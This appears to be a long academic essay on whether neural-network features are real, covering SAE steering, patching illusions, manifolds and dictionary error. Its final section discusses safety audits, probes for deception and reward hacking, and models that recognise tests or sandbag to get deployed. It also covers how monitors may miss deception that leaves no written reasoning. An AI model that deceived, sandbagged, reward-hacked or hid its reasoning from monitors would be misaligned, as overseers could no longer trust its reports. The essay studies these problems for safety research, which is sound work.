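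They also point to a footnote in which Templeton and colleagues report that the effect of removing a latent correlates much better with an estimate based on the latent's influence on the output than with how active the latent is. Ronge and colleagues conclude, and an instrumentalist would agree, that for safety, researchers should care less about what a latent represents and more about what changing it does. They compare this to approving a drug on the basis of trials, without knowing how it affects every molecular pathway.

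### Reading a concept and writing it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how often steering works by comparing methods on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma models. Another language model rated each steered response from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a fluent and helpful answer that leaves out the concept scores 0. The paper also tested how well most of the methods detect the same concepts in text.

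| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

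The difference in means is the average activation for texts with the concept minus the average for texts without it. This simple method beat the dictionaries on both tasks.

The linear probe's result matters more for realism. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, so, like a barometer, it is better for measuring something than for changing it. To see how this can happen, suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation, while something unrelated adds varying amounts of (1, 1). The best probe has weights (1, −1), because these cancel the unrelated part and return the strength of the concept. But adding (1, −1) to an activation adds the concept twice and subtracts one unit of the unrelated thing. Jørgensen and Hansen similarly treat a latent's decoder direction, not its encoder weights, as the feature. A realist who talks about "the direction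 for Arabic script" therefore has to say whether this is the direction that detects the concept or the one that adds it.

Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the dictionaries' low scores. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this by labelling latents with the tags that people attach to their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A latent got the label "baseball" if it was often active in posts with that tag and rarely in others. They kept the 50 best matches and tuned the strength for each latent separately. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still below prompting. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because they picked the latents with the clearest labels from a dictionary of about 131,000.

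Their pipeline also checked whether a latent influences the model's output, but leaving this step out made only a modest difference. So labels based on inputs alone predicted what the latents would do to outputs. Templeton and colleagues relied on the same check, but here it covered many more latents. This is good evidence for realism, at least about the best-matched latents.

Prompting controls a model better than intervening on its features does, but this is weak evidence about whether the features are real. A car's crankshaft is real even though the pedals are a much better way to control the car.

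### A pathway the network never uses

In activation patching, researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state from the first run into the second. If the second run's output changes to match the first's, they infer that this part carries the relevant information. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this inference can fail when the part is a single direction.

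Their smallest example is a network that returns its input unchanged. It turns the input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The first value never reaches the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0. Suppose we run the network on 1 and patch in information from a run on 5:

| | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Run on 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
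| Run on 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch the third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Patch along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Both patches work perfectly. But the second uses a difference in the first value, which does not affect the network's output, to switch on the second value, which no input ever switches on. This patch passes a simple test of control without locating the pathway the network normally uses.

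Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2. Given the start of a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone, the model correctly prefers "Mary" as the next word, using information about which name came first. They patched in this information from sentences with the names in the other order, at a layer of neurons that earlier work had found unimportant for the task. Patching the whole layer made the model's preference 8% stronger, but patching one learned direction within the layer weakened it by 46.7%. When they removed the component of that direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the effect shrank to 13.5%.

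A learned direction in the residual stream did much better, reversing the preference both before and after the same correction. A direction calculated from what later parts of the model read when selecting a name, without training on the output, also reversed the preference. So the paper's criticism does not apply to patching directions in general.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling any of this an illusion and argues that directions like these are facts about the network. It also applies the correction to the third value in the small network, which everyone accepts as the real route. The patch then gives 1.8 instead of 5, so by that test the real route would be an illusion too.

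The figure of 1.8 comes from patching along a vector shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues define a patch using a vector of length 1. With that definition, the corrected patch gives 5, so the accepted direction passes. The suspect direction also passes. Both directions reduce to the same line, (0, 2, 1), once we remove the part of each that can't affect the output. The reply is therefore right that the test can't separate them in this network. Makelov and colleagues say in a footnote that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the hidden values makes the two directions swap roles. The distinction is easier to defend in GPT-2, where such a rotation would have to mix different components of the model.

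Oddly, one direction in GPT-2's layer had a larger effect than the whole layer that contains it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how this happens. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. The direction contributed 46.7% and the whole layer about −8%, so the rest of the layer contributed about −55%.

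A method that looks for the largest effect will tend to pick such parts. Distributed alignment search, a common method for learning a direction to patch, usually does this. On film reviews, its direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as copying the entire final state did. In six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, most of the excess disappeared. A bigger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries a concept. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it is a fair standard for comparison.

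### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

Even when steering along one direction reliably produces an effect, other directions may produce it too. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that makes a small Qwen chat model answer in Python. When asked how to build a bomb, for instance, the steered model wrote a Python class called "Bomb". He then searched for a second vector, perpendicular to the first, that would produce the same activations eight layers later, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. The activation space has 2,048 dimensions, and more than 800 of these vectors made the model write code.

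If each vector showed that the model has a feature for code, the model would have over 800 such features, with no direction in common. Jacob G-W considers whether the model might store common concepts many times over, but doubts that it would need so many copies. The original vector had a length of 7, while the others needed a length of about 20. When he shortened some of them to 7, they stopped working.

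Perhaps there is one direction for code, and every vector has a small component along it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between that direction and 800 perpendicular vectors can add up to at most 1, so a typical cosine is at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. A typical vector of length 20 therefore moves the activation at most about 0.7 in that direction. Averages of many of the vectors didn't produce code at first, but the average of perpendicular vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. After a commenter suggested scaling the averages up again, they did produce code, which supports this explanation.

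This explanation is also testable. In 2,048 dimensions, a random vector of length 20 typically pushes about 0.44 forwards or backwards along any given direction. If a push of 0.7 is enough, at least 5% or so of random vectors of this length should make the model write code. If hardly any do, one direction can't fully explain why the model writes code.

The layers in between are also nonlinear, so they can turn very different activations into similar ones. The search required the vectors to have the same effect eight layers later. A realist could say that the feature is there and can be reached in many ways, so 800 vectors with the same effect need not correspond to 800 separate features.

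### What kind of control counts

Control can still support realism, but only if the intervention keeps activations within the range that ordinary inputs produce. Clamping a latent at ten times its maximum fails this condition, and so does switching on a value that is always 0 on ordinary inputs. Patching a direction can also fail it, by combining two ordinary states into one that no input produces.

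The effect should also be specific, changing the role of one concept and leaving others alone. Setting the toy layer's second neuron to zero lowers the readout for DNA but also raises the one for legal language. If the concept comes in degrees, the intervention should control its degree as well as turn it on or off. A latent that produces soccer at one strength and tennis at the next gives little of this control.

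Finally, researchers should predict the effect and roughly how large it will be before they see it. Someone who tries thousands of latents at twenty strengths each will find some that seem to work. In the modular addition network, by contrast, anyone who knows how the circles work can calculate which answer a given rotation should produce. The direction that Makelov and colleagues calculated for GPT-2 also does well on this test, because earlier work had indicated what it should do and where to look. But it represents only which of two names came first, so it can't show a graded effect.

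Hacking would also require that researchers can use the feature to study something else. The direction for recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a good candidate, since Anthropic's researchers subtracted it to see how the model behaves when it is less likely to notice a test. But the physicists knew what electrons would do to the niobium ball, while Anthropic's researchers understood much less about what else their subtraction changed. Those other changes could have caused some of the extra misbehaviour.

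If a direction met all these conditions, that would be good evidence that the network uses it, which is what a modest realist needs. An instrumentalist could still describe the result as a reliable link between activations and outputs. An ambitious realist would need more than causal control, because two different sets of directions can meet the conditions equally well, as dictionaries P and Q would in the clock example.

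## What linear features leave out

Dictionaries P and Q both describe the hours on the clock perfectly, but neither has a latent for the circle. A list of directions can also omit how concepts relate to each other, and real dictionaries leave part of every activation unexplained. These gaps are a problem for the strong linear representation hypothesis.

### Days in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one direction. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two groups that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be for place names, or into two groups where one stays at zero for some inputs but not others, as when each dog breed has its own direction. If neither is possible, the feature is irreducible.

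Suppose a network places the days of the week on a unit circle, with Monday at 0° and each later day about 51.4° further round. Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). The first coordinate doesn't distinguish the two days, but it narrows the second to two values, so the coordinates aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't make them independent.

The circle is useful for arithmetic, as circles were in the modular addition network. With Monday at 0°, Friday is four steps round, at 205.7°. Five more steps, or 257.1°, make nine in total, which is a full circle of seven plus two. The result is Wednesday's angle, 102.9°, so the step from Sunday to Monday needs no special rule.

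Engels and colleagues searched for such shapes by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days and months in two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and a circle for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On a similar task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. GPT-2 did no better than guessing on either task, so a model can have a circle without being able to use it for arithmetic.

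For Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation from one day's point on the circle to another's and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle. These results show that the models use the plane to determine the day, but not that they add days by rotating around the circle.

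If each day were a single exact point, the seven points would strictly count as reducible, because a line can always pass through two of them and miss the other five. It therefore matters whether anything lies between the days. Adding "very early" or "very late" to a day moved Mistral's activation towards the previous or the next day, as expected if the circle is continuous.

### Counting characters

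*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens, not an image of the page, so it has to track the number of characters in the current line. A linear probe on an early layer predicted this count with an *R*² of 0.985, which might suggest that one direction stores it.

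That conclusion would be wrong, because the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. The probe measured something like height on a spiral staircase, which is enough to tell which step you are on but doesn't describe the staircase's shape.

A curve has two advantages over a line. Normalisation removes most information about an activation's length, so later layers depend on its angle. Seen from the origin, a straight line covers at most 180°, which leaves about 1.2° for each of 150 character counts. A curve in six dimensions can space them further apart. The model can also rotate a curve. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a line width a few characters larger, which makes the heads respond when the line is nearly full.

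Removing the six-dimensional subspace worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit in the remaining space. Inserting the average activation associated with a different character count could change whether the model broke the line.

Ten latents cover the same curve, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 characters, and usually two are active at once. Gurnee and colleagues treat the latents and the curve as two descriptions of one thing. They call the extra pieces in the latent description a "complexity tax", since a single rotation of the curve replaces many interactions between latents. On Dennett's test, this simplicity favours the curve. But the researchers found the curve through the latents, after probing and patching without them had made little progress.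 Finding it also took a lot of work, and was possible because they knew which quantity to look for.

### Three ways to cover a curve

Manifolds are curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional relatives. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., Goodfire, 2026) describes three ways a dictionary can represent one. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own small region, as when a clock has twelve latents and only one is active at a time. In *compact capture*, a small group of latents spans the whole subspace and represents every point. Dictionary P is close to this, because it uses its four latents to represent all twelve hours. In *dilution*, many latents with overlapping regions represent the manifold together, and there are more of them than are needed to span the subspace.

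Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in Llama 3.1 8B, using five types of SAE. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of temperature, where one latent responds to cold weather at one end of the curve and another responds to extreme heat at the other. For calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that were active on years with the same last digit and others that tracked the decade.

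They argue that this explains several known problems with SAEs, including disagreement between seeds and unreliable steering. The clock shows how steering can fail. If the hour is 12 and we add the latent for 3 at full strength, the activation becomes (1, 1), which is at the angle for half past one but 1.41 times as far from the centre as any hour, so no hour would produce it. The explanation for disagreement between seeds also fits the simulation in which different seeds divided a planted plane differently. It is still unclear how much of the disagreement in real models comes from curves.

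Covering a curve may also use up latents that could have represented other features. Suppose twelve evenly spaced latents cover a clock on which the time varies continuously, with only one latent active at once. The average squared error is about 0.023. With 24 latents it falls to about 0.006, so each extra latent reduces the error by about 0.0014 on tokens that mention a time. If one token in 100 does, an extra latent reduces the overall error as much as one that represents a new feature of strength 1 occurring once in about 70,000 tokens. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, the loss is then lower if extra latents cover the clock more finely than if they represent rarer features of the same strength.

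Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated an extreme case in which a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features. They don't know whether this happens in practice. When they let the points on a manifold vary in distance from its centre, SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents much sooner. Engels and colleagues compare the overall shape of the circles in GPT-2 to a cone, which means the points on them also vary in this way, so the problem may be milder in real models.

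### Codes that use size

Circles are still linear in a broad sense, because each lies in a small subspace and the network adds it to its other features. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a code that isn't linear even in this sense. They trained recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single internal state, to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks represented each symbol with the same direction wherever it occurred and used the vector's magnitude to record the symbol's position.

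Suppose the symbol *a* is (1, 0), *b* is (0, 1), and the network multiplies the second symbol in a sequence by 0.1:

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| *a a* | (1.1, 0) |
| *a b* | (1, 0.1) |
| *b a* | (0.1, 1) |
| *b b* | (0, 1.1) |

The four states lie on a straight line, and along it the second symbol alternates between *a* and *b*. A linear probe can therefore read the first symbol perfectly but get at most three of the four second symbols right. The network avoids this problem by reading the largest symbol, outputting it, and then subtracting it, which leaves the next symbol as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion" representation.

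They tested three possible codes by trying to replace one symbol in the stored sequence and checking whether the network then produced the edited version:

| Assumed code | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring symbols | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% |
| Size marks position | 87% | 89% | 91% | 94% |

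This is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis as a claim about all networks. It doesn't contradict the weak hypothesis, and the larger networks did use linear subspaces. The edits based on size worked on those networks too, so a successful edit doesn't show which code a network uses. Csordás and colleagues didn't test transformers, but they suspect that large language models may be under similar pressure, because these models store many features in relatively few dimensions. They note that an onion representation works for reading symbols back in a fixed order, but not for looking up an arbitrary one.

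### Who is on top of whom

Adding feature directions records which concepts are present but not how they relate. For example, if a network adds a direction for "duck" to one for "capybara", a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same activation as a capybara sitting on a duck (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024, *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*).

One solution is to multiply the lower animal's direction by a fixed matrix before adding the two directions. Suppose "duck" is (1, 0, 0, 0), "capybara" is (0, 1, 0, 0), and the matrix moves each number two places to the right. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0). An SAE trained on many such scenes would probably learn four latents for the two animals. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates "echo" features and count them as a kind of false positive.

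A realist could object that the network does have all four directions. The dictionary lacks the matrix, so "duck on top" and "duck underneath" look like unrelated features. Echoes could also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is sometimes a poor one for steering. If a layer stores whether the current word is toxic in one direction and whether the previous word was toxic in another, a probe might use either, while the model's next word might depend mostly on the first. Wattenberg and Viégas present this as a hypothesis, but researchers could test it. If a network uses such a matrix, the same matrix should turn each animal's first direction into its second, even for animals the researchers didn't use to find it.

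Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched a dictionary's directions for parallelograms that reflect relations between concepts, such as the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", but at first found mostly noise. In the model's own activations, one reason was that word length strongly affected the positions of words, although it has nothing to do with meaning. After the researchers removed such distractions, word pairs with the same relation, such as countries and their capitals, lined up much better. They used examples already sorted by relation to do this, so the result is weaker evidence than finding the parallelograms unaided.

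At a larger scale, latents that tended to be active in the same passages also had similar directions, and latents for code and mathematics formed a recognisable region. No such pattern appeared with shuffled labels or random directions. A dictionary for a network with random weights would be a stricter comparison, because related words already occur together in the text.

### The part dictionaries miss

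Researchers call the part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct "dark matter". *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) divides this error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't, the "nonlinear error". If a dictionary always omits an activation's second coordinate, a linear rule predicts the error exactly. For example, the activation (0.9, 0.1) gives the error (0, 0.1). If the dictionary omits the second coordinate only when it is below 0.5, no linear rule works for every input. "Nonlinear error" therefore describes how the error depends on the activation, and doesn't by itself show that the network uses a nonlinear code.

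Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, a linear rule predicted 15–72% of the variance in the error and 70–95% of the variance in its size. Larger dictionaries mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. In middle layers, adding latents while keeping the number of active ones fixed reduced the linear part of the error but left the nonlinear part roughly constant. In some other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little.

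Engels and colleagues suspect that the linear part contains features the dictionary hasn't learned yet, and that the nonlinear part mostly doesn't. New SAEs trained on each part left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and latents from the linear part had slightly more accurate labels. These differences are small. Stronger evidence is that a better way of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, so a crude encoder is probably not the main cause of the nonlinear part. Restoring the nonlinear part also improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so it matters to the model's performance.

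*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports this interpretation. SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error on such text than general SAEs did, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. We would expect this if the general SAEs had lacked room for specialised medical features.

The remaining error could come from curvature in the shapes that activations form. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) analysed 844 public dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Error fell more slowly with dictionary size in layers where these shapes were more strongly curved. In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation between layers. Curvature and error both change with depth, but curvature predicted results for held-out blocks of layers better than depth did.

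Zaher and colleagues then made 150 artificial shapes to vary curvature separately. SAEs reconstructed the flat ones almost perfectly. For the rest, a shape's number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, and curvature was the best predictor of the error left with the largest dictionary.

None of this proves that some error is permanent. Zaher and colleagues could estimate a lower limit for only six real layers, and they don't claim that this limit would persist in an infinitely large dictionary. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about fitted limits in general. They also warn that published figures for dark matter aren't interchangeable, since some measure variance in the activations and others measure the share of the model's behaviour that researchers can explain.

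### Latents that are on much of the time

SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are rare, yet some latents are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. To test whether these "dense" latents are an accident of training, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the subspace of the dense latents from a Gemma model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense ones appeared as before, so something in the activations must cause the dense latents.

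Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. Some pairs track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. That distance is relevant to almost every prediction, so it would not suit a feature that is rarely active. Others make words with a particular first letter more likely. One affects the confidence of the model's next-word predictions and would be hard to identify from the texts that activate it.

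The latents that are most troublesome for realists seem to change meaning with context. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering with a latent from such a pair often moved the model's output towards the topic that latent had tracked in that text. When a judge compared the output with examples from other texts, it usually couldn't tell which latent the researchers had used. Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that people find hard to see. But these latents may work like a computer's registers, which hold different contents at different times. If so, a list with one label per latent would be wrong even if it included every direction the model uses.

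### Lines, curves and anything else

Realists can answer much of this by giving up the claim that features are lines. Engels and colleagues propose that activations are sums of a few irreducible features, each with a small number of dimensions and nearly perpendicular to the others. On this view, a line is the simplest kind of feature because it has only one dimension.

The revised theory is better where it makes predictions that a list of directions doesn't. If the days form a circle, rotating Friday by five steps should give Wednesday, and a late hour should fall between two days. If curvature makes activations hard to reconstruct, flat shapes should be much easier for dictionaries to reconstruct, and they are. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the weights of particular attention heads rotate the counting curve by the right amount, which makes the curve part of a circuit. An instrumentalist can still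 call the curve a convenient summary, but it summarises both the activations and what the weights do.

The theory becomes untestable if any shape is allowed. A smooth curve can pass through any 150 distinct points in order, so the average activations of an untrained network also lie on one. This is Newman's objection applied to curves instead of lists of pairs. The number of dimensions needs a limit too, or a realist could call the whole activation a single feature with several thousand dimensions. The definition of irreducibility doesn't fully solve this. It is purely statistical, and in practice it gives a degree of reducibility that Engels and colleagues describe as "possibly subjective".

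A realist might also allow features that are nonlinear functions of the activation. Csordás and colleagues do this for the onion representation with a decoder that turns the state into a separate feature for each position and reads the symbols with 98% accuracy. But if any reversible function is acceptable, every possible code consists of features, and the onion representation is no longer a counterexample. A realist could instead accept only functions that the network itself computes. The onion representation would still qualify, since the network peels off one symbol at a time. A feature would then be a variable in the computation, but we could no longer predict where in the activations to find it.

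A realist who adds manifolds to the theory has to say in advance which shape to expect, how many dimensions it has, and how the network uses it. For a model that nobody has examined yet, the realist might predict that the months lie in order on a circle in a single plane, and that rotating the activation by 30 degrees in that plane moves the model's answer forward by one month. If the answer stays the same or changes to an unrelated month, the prediction is wrong, even if a more complicated curve fits the activations.

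## What each view allows a safety audit to conclude

A safety audit checks whether an AI model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, often before its developer releases it. Auditors who look inside the model may want to conclude that a worrying feature is present, or that none is. They may also want to conclude that they can rely on a feature to monitor the model, or change one to make the model safer. Realists and instrumentalists can agree on all the measurements and still disagree about which of these conclusions follow.

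### Finding something worrying

Suppose an auditor finds that a latent labelled "deception" is active while a model answers a customer's question. The label alone does little to show that the model is deceiving the customer. A model needs some way to represent deception to summarise a crime novel or warn someone about a scam, so the latent may be active only because the customer mentioned fraud.

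A modest realist may conclude that the model is using a representation of deception if the label is also accurate on unfamiliar texts and if changing the latent changes the answer as predicted. An instrumentalist treats the latent as a lead for choosing which conversations to read first. Peng and colleagues similarly recommend using SAEs in audits to discover concepts that bias a model's outputs and that nobody had thought to check. A structural realist would want dictionaries trained from other seeds to recover the same subspace, since the latent might be only one of several ways to divide it.

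In his essay on the strong feature hypothesis, Lewis Smith distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. One well-supported case of a model planning to mislead someone is an existence proof. It doesn't require a full list of the model's features, and it stands even if most of the model remains unexplained.

Anthropic's audits have produced some evidence of this kind, including from the direction for recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that doesn't use a dictionary. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a written description, and a second learns to rebuild the activation from it. The researchers train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original.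 When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model treated a situation as a test without saying so.

The researchers had to check these findings with other methods because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The copy that writes the descriptions is also a language model, so it might work out something that the original model never did, as a very large probe can. For example, the descriptions sometimes mention a user's occupation when the context reveals it. A realist would want evidence that the original model had used this information, while an instrumentalist can be satisfied if the descriptions help auditors find problems.

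Researchers can measure how useful a tool is for an audit by planting a problem in a model and testing whether the tool helps find it. In 2025 Marks and colleagues had teams search a model for a planted hidden objective, and some of the teams used dictionary features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an automated test in which AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the written descriptions did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. These exercises are weaker evidence about objectives that nobody planted, because a network might store those differently.

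### Finding nothing

Some researchers have hoped to prove that a model is safe by listing all its features. The proposal, which Elhage and colleagues discussed in their work on superposition, would go roughly as follows:

1. Train a dictionary that covers everything the model represents.
2. Label every latent.
3. Search the labels for anything dangerous, such as an intention to deceive.
4. If there is nothing dangerous, conclude that the model is safe.

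Auditing a model by listing its features is attractive because it could cover situations that nobody has tested. However, dictionaries leave part of each activation unexplained, and training with different random seeds produces partly different lists. These are bigger problems than the cost of labelling. At about $200 per million latents, labelling the 34 million latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would cost $6,800.

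Smith's objection would still apply if researchers solved both problems. The argument Smith criticises depends on the strong feature hypothesis, so it requires every representation to be explicit rather than tacit, and to have one meaning that people can read. But a system can pursue a goal that it doesn't represent. A bacterium acts as though it were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, yet it has no inner representation of that goal, only many separate behaviours that together have this effect.

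Similarly, a customer-service model might answer questions about cancelling less clearly than other questions, and recommend yearly contracts to people who ask about monthly ones. A dictionary might contain latents for "questions about cancelling" and "monthly contracts". Both labels would be accurate and harmless, but the model would still act as though it wanted to stop customers from leaving.

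In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give a more extreme example, a model that is just a huge table of stored answers. Some of the answers might mislead people, but the table would store them in the same way as the honest ones. No real model could work entirely like this, because the table would be impossibly large. A more realistic example is a chess program whose search often produces a certain kind of attack that the program represents only tacitly. Smith et al. don't think language models work in exactly this way, but an exhaustive guarantee would have to rule out anything similar.

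If an ambitious realist has a complete dictionary and it contains no feature for deception, they could conclude that the model has no such feature. To rule out deception itself, they would need a further argument that deception requires such a feature. A modest realist doesn't claim to have a complete dictionary, so they can't conclude even that the feature is absent.

An instrumentalist can ask how often the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective. Her methods find 80% of planted objectives and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, the chance falls to

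(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

If her methods would find only 30% of the objectives that arise without anyone planting them, the chance falls only to about 7%. She therefore also needs evidence that planted objectives resemble natural ones.

A structural realist could look for a negative result that doesn't depend on which dictionary is used to divide a layer into features. For example, an auditor might show that no linear readout of the layer separates a model's honest answers from its deceptive ones. But this result would cover only linear readouts, and the auditor would need examples of deceptive answers to test it.

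Developers already have to argue that dangers are absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates it "very unlikely" that the models it covers have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Its four reasons are Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experience with training designed to produce misalignment, the training these models received, and the results of its alignment assessment. None of these is a complete list of the models' features, and Anthropic judges that each reason makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

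Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they don't all fail together. If models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, its assessments of both earlier and current models could be too optimistic. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, no longer sees a way to deeply and reliably understand what AI systems are thinking, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with him. If Nanda is right, auditors will have to keep arguing for absence in this indirect way.

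### Will a monitor keep working?

Monitors check a model while people are using it. Some read what the model writes, and others are probes that read its activations. For example, in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, describes probes for a signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing its task. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

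A monitor for deception can work on new inputs only if different cases of deception have something in common that it can detect. Smith and colleagues compare this to questioning a suspect, which works to the extent that people are more stressed when they lie. The easiest case would be a feature that is always active when the model deceives someone. They leave open whether such a feature exists, and expect that simpler kinds of deception will each have their own mechanism. They distinguish these levels, adapting a scheme from research on animals:

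| Level | In animals and people | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | A stick insect looks like a twig | An image generator produces pictures that pass for real ones |
| Conditioned | A dog whines as if it needs the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before | A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice does so |
| Tactical | A poker player bluffs | A model does badly on a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed |

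The most serious risks come from tactical deception, in which the deceiver acts in order to change what someone else believes. We could test whether the whining dog is doing this by watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the behaviour is probably conditioned. A monitor that catches the model trained on Alice might miss a model that bluffs, and researchers can't test whether it does without examples that they agree are tactical.

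### Examples that nobody can label

Such examples are hard to find. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether some documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false answer, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent's posture and tone of voice, as if it were writing fiction, and an actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications.

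A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very difficult to get Gemini to stop claiming this. In that case "I am Qwen" may be closer to an honest mistake than to a lie. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself correctly.

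Researchers could label only the cases in which a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Those labels are usually clear, but every positive example then contains a written intention, so the test can't show whether a monitor would catch deception without one. Smith and colleagues said in 2025 that models struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out their plans. That is less reassuring now because Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

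Using further training to plant a false belief or a lie doesn't avoid the problem either. Researchers would still have to show that the model holds the belief. Smith and colleagues cite work by Slocum and colleagues in which training on invented documents sometimes failed to implant a belief, especially an implausible one. Smith and colleagues are more hopeful about studying agents that act, because their actions can contradict what they say. Reward hacking is a good target for this reason, since researchers can often compare an agent's report with what it did to the test.

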